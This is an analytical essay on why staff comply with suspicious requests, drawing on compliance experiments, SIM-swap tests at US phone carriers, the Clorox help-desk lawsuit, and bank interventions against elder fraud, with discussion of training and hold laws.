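The second experiment tested whether people comply because they don't know they can refuse. The experimenter told some participants that they had the right to say no and that refusing would not affect their payment. When asked later, 81% of the people who had received or imagined this notice knew they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30% of the rest. But 83% of the people who heard the notice handed over their phones, compared with 90% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also didn't feel significantly freer to refuse. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons and not because they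 lack information. If so, a teller who is told she can refuse may complete the fourth of the five steps, knowing what to do, but not the fifth, deciding to do it.

It is much less clear how many participants suspected anything. According to the experimenters' notes on the first experiment, 56 of the 103 handed over their phones without hesitating. Another 28 asked a question first, usually to clarify the instructions, and only two expressed unease, scepticism or an objection. Many may have trusted a university laboratory.

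Some may also have complied without thinking. Sommers and Bohns mention an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer in which a stranger asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. People let him go first as often when he said he needed "to make copies", which was no reason to go first, as when he said he was in a rush.

The second experiment asked participants what a reasonable person would do. Of the 91 people who had handed over unlocked phones, 17 said that a reasonable person would have refused. These 17 are the most likely to have overridden a doubt, although they answered afterwards and may have formed the opinion only then. Even a participant who was reluctant to hand over a phone may not have suspected the person asking for it.

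The evidence that outsiders underestimate compliance is stronger. During six months in 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search, and all but three agreed. Sommers and Bohns offered 99 people a dollar for guessing the number to within three, and their average guess was 65%. In later experiments, reported in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (2024), Sommers and Bohns extended the work to bag searches and a more representative sample, again paying for accurate predictions, and people still underestimated compliance.

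Requesters make the same mistake. In earlier research by Bohns and colleagues, participants approached more than 14,000 strangers with requests such as lending a phone, telling a lie or vandalising a library book. The strangers found it harder to say no than the participants expected, and they agreed less often when the request came by email or on a flyer than when it was made in person. A colleague who stands at somebody's desk asking for an exception may therefore not realise how much pressure he is applying, and may sincerely take a yes as agreement.

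Managers and investigators who later ask why a reviewer didn't just refuse will probably overestimate how easy it was to refuse, like the people who only imagined the phone request.

### When the requester has authority

Requests by email are easier to refuse than requests in person, but a caller with authority can get people to comply by telephone. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues ran an experiment on hospital nurses who did not know they were taking part. A man rang each nurse, gave the name of a doctor she had never heard of, and told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. He said he would sign for it later.

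The online summary *An Experimental Study Of Nurse-physician Relationships Pdf* reports that 21 of the 22 nurses in an experiment would have given an overdose of a drug. The researchers had invented the drug and put a bottle of it in the cabinet. It was not on the hospital's approved list, and the label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose.

Rank and Jacobson tried to repeat Hofling's experiment in 1977 and got nearly the opposite result. Their nurses received an order for an overdose of Valium, a drug they knew, and were free to talk to their colleagues. Two of the 18 complied, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*. The nurses also knew the doctor, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*.

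Chance can't explain such a large difference, even with so few nurses. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to almost 100% for Hofling's result and from about 1% to 35% for the later one. But the caller, the drug and the chance to consult all changed between the studies, which were also 11 years apart and used different nurses, so we can't tell from the two results how much each change contributed. Testing every combination of the three would take eight versions of the experiment, or 160 nurses at 20 per version.

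Each change could plausibly have mattered. According to Simply Psychology, Rank and Jacobson thought that nurses could more easily justify defying the doctor when they knew what an overdose of the drug would do. A nurse who knows Valium can object that the dose would harm the patient without questioning the doctor's honesty or competence. With Astroten, she can cite only the label against a doctor who presumably knows more about the drug than she does.

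Talking to a colleague lets a nurse check a doctor's order without telling him that she doubts it. It may also give her someone to share the blame if he is angry. The effect of knowing the doctor is harder to guess. Refusing a man she will see tomorrow is more awkward, but she may also find it easier to ring him back and ask whether he meant that dose.

The familiar drug could also have made the nurses more likely to notice the problem. The 21 nurses who obeyed in Hofling's study may include some who missed the maximum dose on the label, some who explained it away and some who were afraid to object. The fall from 21 in 22 to 2 in 18 may come partly from nurses recognising an overdose they would otherwise have missed, and partly from nurses feeling able to act on a doubt. The counts can't separate these effects, and they don't reliably show how often nurses in other hospitals would obey.

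### Giving people the words to refuse

Perhaps people who know they can refuse still can't think of a polite way to do it. *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer* (Schlund, Sommers and Bohns, 2024) tested this with the phone request. The experimenter told every participant that refusing would not affect payment. One group heard only that they could refuse, while the other heard which words to use, such as "I'd rather not."

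| Experiment | Participants | Complied when told they could refuse | Complied when also given the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 174 | 80% | 70% |
| Pilot for the second | 38 | 95% | 58% |
| Second | 323 | 83% | 78% |

Participants who had the words felt freer to refuse in all three experiments. The increase was modest in the two main experiments, from 4.3 to 4.7 and from 4.5 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The effect on what people did is uncertain. The pilot found a large drop in compliance, but it had only 19 people in each group, and the larger experiment with the same script did not reproduce the result. When the two main experiments are combined, having the words multiplied the odds of refusing by about 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 2.37, which is compatible with either no effect or a useful one.

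Schlund and colleagues find the result encouraging because they want people's consent to be voluntary. Someone who feels freer to say no and still says yes may have given better consent. The result is less encouraging for a bank, because a teller who feels freer to refuse a fraudulent wire but still sends it hasn't prevented the fraud.

The experimenter also gave participants the words for refusing when he made the request, which signalled that he would not take offence if they used them. An employer can give its staff a sentence for refusing, but it cannot promise that the customer will take it well, and a fraudster will probably try to make staff feel rude for using it. Just telling people they are free to say no tends to increase compliance, according to a meta-analysis that Schlund and colleagues cite.

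No one in these experiments practised refusing. Participants heard the phrase once and had to decide within seconds. Rehearsal might do more, since a teller who has already said the phrase aloud to a colleague playing an angry customer won't have to find the words while working up the nerve to refuse. A fair test would give trained and untrained staff the same planted request some weeks after the training and count how many stop it. Asking staff at the end of the course whether they feel able to refuse wouldn't settle the question, because the phone experiments improved that feeling but left it unclear whether more people actually refused.

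## Customer-service staff and requests that fail a check

When researchers tested the identity checks that callers face at five American phone carriers, staff usually approved the request, often after several wrong answers. They did so even though a check that applies to every caller should make refusing easier, since a wrong answer gives the help-desk worker a reason that has nothing to do with her opinion of the caller.

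### How the check works

A SIM card links a phone number to a phone. A customer whose card stops working can call the carrier and ask it to move the number to a new card. If the carrier does this for an impostor, the impostor receives the customer's calls and texts, including the one-time codes that many websites send to confirm who is logging in. *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) examined 145 websites that use such codes and found 17 where control of the phone number could be enough to take over an account.

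Before moving a number, the carrier's representative asks the caller to prove their identity. The proof may be something the customer knows, such as a PIN, or a one-time code sent to the customer's phone or email. It may also be a detail from the carrier's records, such as an address or the date of the last payment. Four of the five carriers used PINs, and their representatives always asked for the PIN first.

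A caller who gives a wrong answer usually gets another question. T-Mobile representatives always asked for the PIN, then a one-time code, then details of recent calls, while the order at the other carriers varied from call to call. Representatives had some discretion over how many guesses to allow and what to accept. On four calls to the three largest carriers, they accepted a different kind of call record from the one they normally asked for. Representatives could apparently see the right answers on their screens, and at two carriers the software let them transfer the number even if the caller had answered nothing correctly.

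### Fifty calls to five carriers

Lee and colleagues opened ten prepaid accounts with each of five carriers and used each account for at least a week. Between May and July 2019, research assistants called to have the 50 numbers moved to new SIM cards. They followed a script and gave correct answers only when a stranger with few resources might know them. Otherwise they gave a wrong answer or said they had forgotten. In this planted test, the researchers owned all the accounts, so nobody lost a number, but the representatives heard what an impostor might have said.

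| Carrier | Numbers moved, out of 10 | After one right answer | With no right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| T-Mobile | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Verizon | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Tracfone | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| US Mobile | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The carriers moved 39 of the 50 numbers, stopping 22% of the attempts. Jessica Rosenworcel, then acting head of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, said the study found that four out of five SIM swap attempts in the United States succeed. That claim is too broad, because the study tested one script on prepaid accounts, which made up about a fifth of US connections in 2019, and real impostors may know more or less than the research assistants did. The researchers also tried one contract account at each of three carriers and found hints of stronger checks, but three calls are too few to tell.

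On 30 of the 39 successful calls, the caller answered one question correctly after failing every earlier one. The carriers generally treated one correct answer as enough, so these representatives were probably following the rules. The correct answer was about recent calls 21 times and the latest payment 9 times, and Lee and colleagues consider both kinds of question insecure.

The rule about one right answer discards evidence. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 callers are impostors, impostors always fail the PIN question, and a tenth of honest customers have forgotten their PIN. Then about 1% of the callers who fail the question are impostors. That is below the 2% refusal threshold from the earlier bank example, so the representative is right to try another question.

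Suppose the caller also fails the one-time code. If a tenth of the honest customers who forgot their PIN also fail the code, the chance that he is an impostor rises to 9%. If half of them fail it, perhaps because people who lose a phone lose several credentials together, the chance is only about 2%. If impostors pass a third question as often as customers do, passing it doesn't change either figure. But under the carriers' rule, a caller who passed it got the transfer, no matter how many questions he had failed.

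Callers could not answer any of the questions that Tracfone and US Mobile asked, so representatives there had to refuse or make an exception. Nobody at the three larger carriers faced that choice. The two carriers' representatives moved the number on 9 of 20 calls (45%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 68%). Callers succeeded less often at these two carriers than at the larger three, but staff at these two most clearly broke the procedure.

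*Security policy audits* (2022), which looks back on the calls Lee and colleagues studied, reports that some representatives forgot to check the caller's identity and others went ahead after the caller had failed the check. Only the second group had a warning to ignore, and they may have explained it away because customers often forget their details. Lee and colleagues put both kinds of call, nine in all, under "no authentication" and did not record any calls, so we can't tell in how many of the nine the representative was suspicious and went ahead anyway.

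### Helping the caller pass

Some representatives helped the callers answer. Lee and colleagues list ten cases where staff gave away account details before the caller had passed a check, eight of them at US Mobile. An AT&T representative revealed the months of two dates on the account, let the caller keep guessing the days, and said whether the guesses were getting closer. Representatives treated these details as hints and said they would accept the caller once he remembered the rest.

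A representative who thought she was talking to an impostor would be very unlikely to give hints unless she was in on the fraud. The hints suggest that these representatives believed the callers and saw the question as another obstacle between a customer and a working phone. Most of a customer-service job is helping people past such obstacles. But once the representative has supplied part of the answer, a correct reply is much weaker evidence of the caller's identity.

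Common ways of measuring service work could encourage this. Many call centres track the average length of calls and ask callers afterwards whether they were satisfied. A wrong approval scores well on both measures, because the call is short and the impostor got what he wanted. A refusal tends to mean a longer call and an annoyed caller, whether or not he is honest. By these measures, the 39 transfers would count as problems solved and the 11 refusals as failures. The real customer's complaint will probably reach a different representative, so it may never appear in the figures of the one who approved the request.

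Such targets plausibly cause wrong approvals, but the carrier study can't show this because Lee and colleagues did not compare staff who worked under different targets. The representatives may instead have given hints out of kindness. A carrier could test this by choosing half its staff at random, excluding calls with a failed check from their speed and satisfaction figures, and then placing planted calls to both halves. With about 90 planted calls to each half, one per employee, it would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 55% to 75%. It would also have to count the honest customers each half turned away.

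In *Protecting Consumers from SIM-Swap and Port-Out Fraud* (2023), the FCC decided against restricting performance incentives for staff who move phone numbers. It said the restriction would be too broad and could stifle competition and keep customers from special offers. Those reasons don't show whether incentives lead staff to approve fraudulent requests.

### Clorox's allegation that nobody checked

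Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, is suing the IT company Cognizant, which ran Clorox's help desk, over a cyberattack in August 2023. According to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification*, help-desk staff had to verify callers through a Clorox system called MyID and notify the relevant people after any reset. Clorox alleges that an intruder got past all the identity checks twice in one day. According to the lawsuit, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), the intruder asked for credentials and "Cognizant handed the credentials right over".

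Cognizant blames Clorox's own security. According to CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, Cognizant says Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. In March 2026, Atkins reported in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* that a California judge had dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the $380 million suit continue. Clorox's allegations remain unproven.

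If Clorox is right, the help-desk workers had no failed check to override because they never asked a question the caller could get wrong. Encouraging them to act on their doubts would do little good if they had none, but software that required a check before every reset would have made them look for a reason to doubt the caller. A worker might also skip a check because she has a doubt and doesn't want it confirmed, and the call transcripts Clorox relies on might not show that.

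### Taking the decision out of the representative's hands

Lee and colleagues recommend better training but say that it isn't enough without technical safeguards, such as software that won't move a number until the caller has passed a check. In their study, such software would have stopped the nine transfers in which the caller passed no check, raising the catch rate from 22% to 40%. The other 30 would still have gone through because those callers passed a check. To stop those, the carriers would also have had to drop the weak questions. All but one of the carriers already had more secure methods available. In January 2020, T-Mobile told the researchers that it had stopped using call records to identify customers.

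Software that requires callers to pass a check also gives helpful representatives more reason to coach them, so it works better if representatives can't see the answers. Rules the FCC adopted in November 2023 require carriers to keep protected account information from staff who take calls until the caller has passed a check. Carriers may not identify customers by readily available biographical details, account information, recent payments or call records. Before moving a number, they must also notify the customer, who knows whether the request is genuine. They must offer a free lock that blocks transfers until the customer removes it.

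The FCC's rules cite the Princeton research more than 50 times, according to Lee and colleagues. In July 2024, three days before the original deadline for some of the rules, the FCC postponed compliance with all of them. Carriers would not have to comply until the White House budget office had reviewed the rules' paperwork requirements (tlp.law, *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date*, 2024).

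The FCC requires carriers to have a procedure for failed checks but lets them design it, because T-Mobile argued that customers often lose or forget their credentials. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, wanted to require a procedure only when a carrier had reason to think that repeated attempts were fraudulent. The FCC rejected this because CTIA had not explained how a carrier could recognize fraudulent attempts without a procedure. CTIA's proposal would have made the response to a failed check depend on someone becoming suspicious, and the representatives who gave hints apparently were not suspicious.

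Software can also catch patterns that can't be seen in a single call. EPIC's *APA Comments*, a submission to the FCC by an American privacy group, cites a case in which a carrier did not act when an intruder tried to move 40 accounts to the same device. A representative handling one of those calls would probably have noticed nothing odd. EPIC also cites two cases in which AT&T failed to prevent the fraud even though the targeted customers had contacted the company. A lock on those customers' accounts would have required whoever took the next call to act on their suspicions.

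T-Mobile says that successful SIM swaps against its customers have fallen by more than 99% since 2022, according to EconoTimes' *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks*. This suggests that a carrier can nearly eliminate the fraud. But T-Mobile credits several measures, including identity checks and account locks, and the figure doesn't separate the effect of removing staff discretion from the effects of the other measures. It also doesn't count the honest customers who failed the new checks.

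### What a strict rule costs honest callers

Many honest customers fail a check because of the problem that made them call. Someone who has lost her phone can't read a code sent to it, and she may have kept her PIN there too. Some prepaid customers give the carrier so little information when they sign up that it has almost nothing to check them against. CTIA warned the FCC that delaying every transfer by a day would leave people with lost or broken phones unable to keep in touch with friends or call emergency services.

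In the invented example, a strict rule stops all 10 impostors but also blocks between 100 and 500 honest customers who fail both the PIN and the code. The rule is worth having only if a stolen number does at least 10 to 50 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That may well be true when the number protects somebody's savings, but the harm of a wrong refusal depends heavily on what the blocked customer can do next. She loses a few hours if she can show identification in a shop that afternoon, but may lose her number for weeks if she is abroad or her carrier has no shops.

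As a compromise, Lee and colleagues suggest that after a failed check the carrier could wait 24 hours and alert the customer by text or email. The FCC decided not to require this or a delay on every transfer, because of the burden on legitimate customers, but it lets carriers use delays where they think fraud is likely. In the example, a delay on every transfer affects 10,000 callers, but a delay after two failures affects only 110 to 510. The FCC also thought that having two employees approve each transfer could work well, but AT&T persuaded it that requiring this every time would burden honest customers too much.

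Exceptions bring back some of the discretion that a strict rule removes. CTIA asked the FCC to consider letting travellers who can't remember a PIN use the weaker kinds of proof. The FCC refused, calling this a significant loophole, and told carriers to use alternatives such as email. It did make an exception for survivors of domestic abuse, who have a legal right to separate their phone line from an abuser's account. When a survivor asks to do this, the carrier must try several ways of identifying them if necessary. A survivor who doesn't control the account may need a second or third attempt to get a safe phone, though repeated attempts also helped the callers in the carrier study.

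The FCC relied on arguments from companies and researchers about these burdens, without measuring how many honest customers a stricter check would block. Its rules won't provide that number, because they require carriers to count all requests, failed requests and successful frauds, but not to record whether a failed request came from an impostor or a forgetful customer. A carrier could estimate how many refused callers were honest by following up with a random sample of them and counting those who later prove who they are.

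## Bank staff who suspect a scam

A customer who has fallen for a scam really is the account holder, so a better identity check would not help the bank teller. The teller has to judge in a few minutes' conversation whether somebody has deceived the customer, and the fraudster may have rehearsed that conversation with the customer.

### From the first cue to the payout

AARP, an American organisation for people aged 50 and over, describes a case at a Fifth Third Bank branch in Columbus, Ohio. A visibly shaken woman in her sixties asked for $15,000 in cash, saying she wanted to buy her husband a boat. The teller offered a cashier's check or a wire transfer, but she turned both down. The branch manager, India Pitts, took her into a private office and asked about the boat, but the woman couldn't give any details. After 20 minutes she began to explain that callers posing as a sheriff and a judge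 had threatened to arrest her for missing jury duty unless she put the money into a cryptocurrency machine.

Even then she was not completely convinced. Pitts put her in touch with the bank's fraud department and the local police, and asked her to fetch her phone from her car, where the fraudster had been on hold for 40 minutes. She finally believed it was a scam after officers at a police station told her there was no warrant for her arrest.

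The first cue in this case was weak, since people do buy boats. The customer's inability to describe the boat was more telling, and so was her insistence on cash, because a boat seller would probably accept a cashier's check. If Pitts had stopped after the first question, she would have had a plausible answer from a customer in a hurry, and the bank would probably have paid.

Dominique, an 88-year-old New Zealander, told her branch manager that the $20,000 in cash she was withdrawing was a present for her grandchildren. She was calm, and the story needed few details. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme did not uphold her complaint. It found that the bank had followed its policy for large withdrawals, and said that a bank that sees no warning signs of a scam must carry out the customer's instructions.

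A plausible reason for a withdrawal should barely reassure a teller, because scammers coach victims to give one. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the withdrawal is part of a scam, and that 95% of honest customers and 80% of coached victims can give a plausible reason. After hearing one, she should still put the chance at about 4%. She will probably feel much more reassured than that, because the customer has answered her only question.

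Alice, the 84-year-old in the other New Zealand case, had also learned to answer "for family reasons". Each time she sent money abroad, she completed a form declaring that she had made checks and was sure it was not a scam. The form was useless as a safeguard because she believed what she declared, though the bank later cited it in its defence. The teller who eventually rang the fraud team compared her answer with her payment record, which the fraudster could not change.

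By then Alice had lost $114,000. According to the Banking Ombudsman Scheme, she and the bank agreed to split the losses after the day one teller handled two of her payments, and the bank paid her $49,000.

Asking for more information can also defeat a scammer's coaching. KFF Health News' *Banks Are Becoming Bulwarks Against Scams for Vulnerable Seniors* describes a 76-year-old woman in Rhode Island whose caller told her to move about $250,000 out of her investment account and say it was for real estate. Her adviser said the firm could not approve this without more information about the property, and the caller gave up on that account. He then sent her to her bank for $70,000 in cash. The teller said the branch didn't give out that much and quietly messaged the manager, who had known the customer for years. The manager took her aside to talk, and the scam ended with a call to the police.

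The two employees could point to a missing document and an amount the branch did not hand out, so neither had to accuse her of anything. Such facts are easier to mention than a suspicion.

### What stopped staff who already suspected abuse

Most bank employees have probably suspected at some time that a customer was being financially abused. *Safeguarding Older People from Financial Abuse* (Phelan, O'Donnell and McCarthy, 2019) surveyed 898 staff at Irish banks, and 66.5% said they had.

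Gilhooly and colleagues interviewed 20 British bank workers, who described 35 cases. Eleven involved a third party who seemed to be taking control of an older customer's money, ten involved a large cash withdrawal, and nine involved something odd in the customer's accounts or bills. Each cue was a departure from what the worker thought was normal for that customer. The workers noticed 20 of the cases themselves and heard about the other 15 from someone else, such as a relative or colleague.

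Only three of the 35 cases were scams such as fake lottery prizes, so the interviews are better evidence about suspected relatives and companions, who may be standing next to the customer at the counter, than about strangers on the telephone.

The researchers also counted the barriers that workers mentioned when they had wanted to intervene and had not felt able to.

| Barrier | Mentions by bank workers | Mentions by health workers |
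|---|---|---|
| Policy and legislation | 40 | 8 |
| Work environment | 14 | 4 |
| Involvement of a family member | 11 | 14 |
| Lack of experience | 7 | 6 |
| Identifying the abuse | 6 | 14 |

Rules made up about half of the bank workers' barriers, and difficulty in recognising abuse only 8%. Recognition made up 30% of the health workers' barriers. Gilhooly and colleagues chose both groups because they had suspected abuse, so this selection doesn't by itself explain the bank workers' low figure. Bank workers seem to have been fairly confident about what they were seeing but much less sure what they were allowed to do about it, which puts their difficulty at the fourth step of the five-step model.

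Many bank workers said the Data Protection Act stopped them from reporting their suspicions, but they generally could not explain which part of the Act did so. An investment manager worried that the bank might break the law by reporting a customer's affairs if staff had misread the signs.

The published guidance would have been little help to a cashier with a customer waiting, because it conflicted on whether a bank could report a suspected case without the customer's consent. Gilhooly and colleagues, citing the British Bankers' Association, write that a bank could not report a case if the customer refused consent, and that it committed an offence if it contacted the police or the family before filing a report with the Serious Organised Crime Agency. *Detection and prevention of financial abuse against elders* (Harries, Davies and colleagues, 2014), by mostly the same researchers, cites other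 guidance under which a bank could share information with the police or social services without consent to prevent a crime.

Some workers may also have used the Act as an excuse to avoid an awkward conversation. It is hard to distinguish them in interviews from workers the Act actually deterred, since both would probably describe the law as a barrier. A bank could test this by telling staff clearly in writing what they may do and seeing whether they intervene more often.

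The other common barriers need different remedies. One cashier said she would have taken the customer into an interview room, "but there's no way I can leave the counter". The conversation that saved the woman in Columbus took a manager 20 minutes, so a branch can only intervene like this if it has enough staff. Bank workers also found it hard to tell whether a relative was exploiting the customer or helping. A family doctor in the study said she would readily report a neighbour or a paid carer, but found the same behaviour by a relative complicated.

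### Why staff say on paper that they would act

Harries and colleagues gave 70 bank and finance professionals 35 short descriptions of older customers. Each description combined up to seven facts, including the customer's age, mental state and financial problem, and who controlled the money. For each one, participants rated from 0 to 100 how certain they were that abuse was occurring and how likely they were to act. Certainty averaged 56 and likelihood of acting averaged 63, with a correlation of 0.98 between them.

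Barriers could still be holding many people back, as the interviews suggest, even if people seem to act slightly more readily than they suspect. Harries and colleagues calculated the correlation from the average ratings for each description, which removes the differences between people. If a third of the participants would never act and the rest always acted in proportion to their certainty, the correlation could still be close to 1. It mainly shows that the descriptions that made the group more suspicious also made it more inclined to act.

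The averages are no more reassuring if we read them as probabilities. In the earlier invented example, holding a payment was worthwhile at a suspicion of 0.5%, and refusing it at 2%. A 56% chance of abuse is far above both thresholds, so staff who did nothing in more than a third of such cases would be acting too rarely. The lowest averages for any description were 15 for certainty and 14 for acting, and even a 15% chance of fraud would justify a short hold. However, the participants gave their ratings on a line labelled only with words at its ends, so their answers may not be probabilities.

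"Action" could also mean anything from asking a polite question to blocking the account, so two participants with very different intentions could both have answered 90. The researchers asked separately what people would do but left those answers for another paper. The interviewed workers mostly described a harder kind of action, such as reporting a customer's relative to an outside body.

The people and circumstances differed too. Only 10 of the 70 participants were cashiers or customer advisers, and most of the rest were managers, who have more authority and can leave the counter. The participants had volunteered for a study of elder abuse and spent a median of 19 minutes on all 35 descriptions, about half a minute each. No description included the customer's own explanation, and no customer became angry.

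The participants judged each cue without hearing anyone explain it away, and this omission probably matters most for scams. An unusual cash withdrawal was one of the weakest cues, with certainty about 31 points lower than for a customer trying to claim an overseas prize. It is also what a teller sees when a fake police officer has sent the customer to the bank. The teller's suspicion starts low, and the customer's rehearsed answer lowers it further.

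### What BankSafe training changed

Training might help staff who lack knowledge or the confidence to use it. In BankSafe, AARP's free online course for bank employees, trainees play a teller and decide what to do as a fraudster targets an older customer. Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report* describes the course as focused on prevention "as opposed to simply recognizing and reporting exploitation".

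Virginia Tech's gerontology centre evaluated the BankSafe course in a six-month pilot with 1,816 employees at nearly 500 branches in 11 states. According to AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019), trained employees each saved customers an average of $865, compared with $70 for untrained employees. In total, the trained group saved customers $900,915 and the untrained group $54,384.

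Trained staff saved about 12 times as much per employee as untrained staff. AARP often says 16 times, which is the ratio of the two groups' totals. Part of that difference comes from group size, since dividing each total by the average per employee gives about 1,040 trained employees and 775 untrained ones.

One customer accounts for much of the trained group's savings. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports that one customer in the pilot avoided losing $500,000. That customer must have dealt with a trained employee, because the untrained group saved far less than that in total. Without this case, the trained group saved about $385 per employee, five and a half times as much as the untrained group. That would still be a large effect, but removing one case cuts the trained group's average by more than half, so the average is a poor guide to what another bank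 should expect.

It is also unclear how employees ended up in each group. Gunther, who runs BankSafe for AARP, told Congress in April 2026 that the research was a "random control study" of nearly 200 financial institutions (*Safeguarding Main Street*). AARP's other accounts give 82 institutions and mention a control group but not random assignment. If banks or employees chose whether to take part, the trained group may have been keener to stop fraud even before the training.

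The published summaries also don't explain who decided that a sum had been "saved". If employees reported it themselves, the training could have raised the total by teaching them to recognise and record a success. A customer who leaves without the money may also come back for it the next day. AARP's later claim that BankSafe has saved more than $560 million is based partly on the pilot and partly on what AARP calls "self-reported consumer account data", so it can't independently confirm the pilot's results.

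The pilot's other results suggest that the course helped employees both notice exploitation and act on it. Trained employees' scores on a test about exploitation rose by 133%, compared with 33% for the others, which suggests they became better at noticing it. They also asked more questions when they saw a warning sign, and their confidence in recognising, preventing and reporting abuse grew four times as much as the others' did.

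Trained staff reported suspected exploitation at more than four times the rate of untrained staff and saved 12 times as much money. Excluding the $500,000 case, their savings per report were at most about 1.4 times as high, and nearly all of the extra savings were associated with extra reports. Including that case raises the figure to about three times, which could be misread as evidence that trained staff had also become much better at acting on a suspicion. The extra reports could have come from employees who noticed signs they would previously have missed, or from employees who would previously have kept quiet about their suspicions. The pilot's results therefore cannot show how much less often staff overrode their suspicions because of the course.

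In a randomised trial described in *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse*, participants rated how certain they were of abuse and separately chose what to do about it. The researchers compared both answers with those of experts. Training improved decisions, but participants judged only written cases.

Even well-trained staff miss some scams. Everyone at the Rhode Island woman's branch had taken the BankSafe course. Later, another older woman withdrew $9,000 there for a kitchen renovation, and nobody noticed anything wrong until the money had gone to a scammer. According to Gunther, trained staff who intervene prevent the loss about half the time. In many of the other cases, the customer presumably insisted on going ahead.

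### Powers to hold a payment or call the police

When a customer insists on making a suspicious payment, the teller needs a way to delay it. Many American states now allow financial firms to hold a payment if they suspect someone is exploiting an older or vulnerable customer. A rule from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, gives brokers a similar power nationally.

| Rule | Who may hold payments | Longest hold |
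|---|---|---|
| State laws based on a 2016 model act | Mostly brokers and investment advisers | Up to 25 days, plus 10 with official approval |
| FINRA Rule 2165 | Brokers | 55 business days |
| Idaho (2025) and Georgia (2026) | Banks and other financial institutions | 30 business days |
| North Carolina (July 2026) | Banks and other financial institutions | 60 business days |

The law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Newly Enacted North Carolina Law Seeks to Encourage Proactive Efforts* details the three newest laws. North Carolina also lets a bank refuse a suspicious payment. InvestmentNews' *Maine bill allows firms to delay transactions to protect older clients* (2025) reports that Maine lawmakers passed a bill allowing holds for residents aged 62 or over. The U.S. House of Representatives' *STOP Senior Fraud Act* (2026) would let institutions nationwide delay or refuse suspicious payments.

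How much suspicion a hold requires depends on the rule's wording. FINRA's rule applies when a firm "reasonably believes" that exploitation is happening or that somebody will attempt it. Under Georgia's law, a bank needs "reasonable cause to suspect" that a payment may contribute to exploitation, according to the Georgia Department of Banking and Finance's *Financial Institution Transaction Hold Authority*. A teller might well take "believes" to mean that fraud is more likely than not. She would then let through many payments that she could have checked with a day's delay and a phone call.

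A hold of several weeks can cost the customer far more than the $50 in the earlier example, so it makes sense to require little evidence for a short hold and more for a long one. FINRA's rule is somewhat similar, since a firm can hold for the full 55 days only if it has reported the case to a state authority or a court and still has grounds for its belief.

All these laws allow banks to hold a payment but don't require it. They help a teller who sees that a payment looks wrong but thinks she has no power to stop it, provided she knows about the law. The American Bankers Association Foundation surveyed 158 banks in 2024 for *State 'Hold' Laws and Elder Financial Exploitation Prevention*. Of the banks in states with hold laws, 78% trained branch staff on the law, and half had used it.

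Of the 42 banks that had used a hold law, 43% said it had helped prevent exploitation, and a third said it was too early to tell. Customers reacted badly at 45% of these banks, and at 17% some closed their accounts. These are the banks' own impressions, and banks will tend to believe that the payments they stopped were fraudulent.

*Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) provides better evidence. Thirty states adopted the model act's provisions at different times up to 2020, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had adopted them with changes in states that had not yet. After adoption, financial firms reported fewer cases of elder financial abuse to the US Treasury. In another version of the paper, the fall was 0.3 cases a month per county by the second year and 0.6 by the fourth, or 7% and 15% of a standard deviation.

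A fall in reports could just mean that firms reported less. For example, a broker who settles her doubts by ringing the customer's daughter may no longer see a need to file a report. Carlin and colleagues therefore also examined crimes recorded by local police. They found that financial crimes against older people fell too, especially those involving large sums, which makes a real fall in abuse more likely.

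The result does not isolate the effect of holds, because the same laws let firms discuss their suspicions with a trusted contact, such as a relative or friend. Alabama's head of securities regulation told the researchers that firms handled nine in ten cases by contacting that person and stopped payments as a last resort. Most of the laws also covered brokers and advisers, who tend to know their clients better than tellers know their customers.

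Calling a customer's family works best when the scammer is a stranger, because a trusted contact may be the person exploiting the customer. According to Next Avenue, a relative was the suspected exploiter in 70% of the BankSafe cases in which staff saved money. North Carolina's law lets a bank skip any contact it suspects.

BankSafe's evaluators counted a rise in reports as a success, while Carlin and colleagues counted a fall as one. Both may be right, since training can uncover more of the existing abuse and a new law can deter some of it. But a bank can't judge its staff by the number of reports alone, because that number depends on how much abuse there is as well as how much of it staff notice.

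Under the Banking Protocol, staff in British bank branches who think a customer may be a victim of fraud can call the local police while the customer is still there. The police can then intervene and investigate. The protocol began after Gilhooly and colleagues conducted their interviews, and it removes much of the uncertainty described by the bank workers they interviewed, because staff know whom to call and have permission to do it. A police officer may also persuade a customer who has stopped listening to the bank, as happened in Columbus.

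The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade association, gives an example from April 2025. Two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters and came to their branch because the company wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. An employee made a Banking Protocol call, and the police arrested both roofers.

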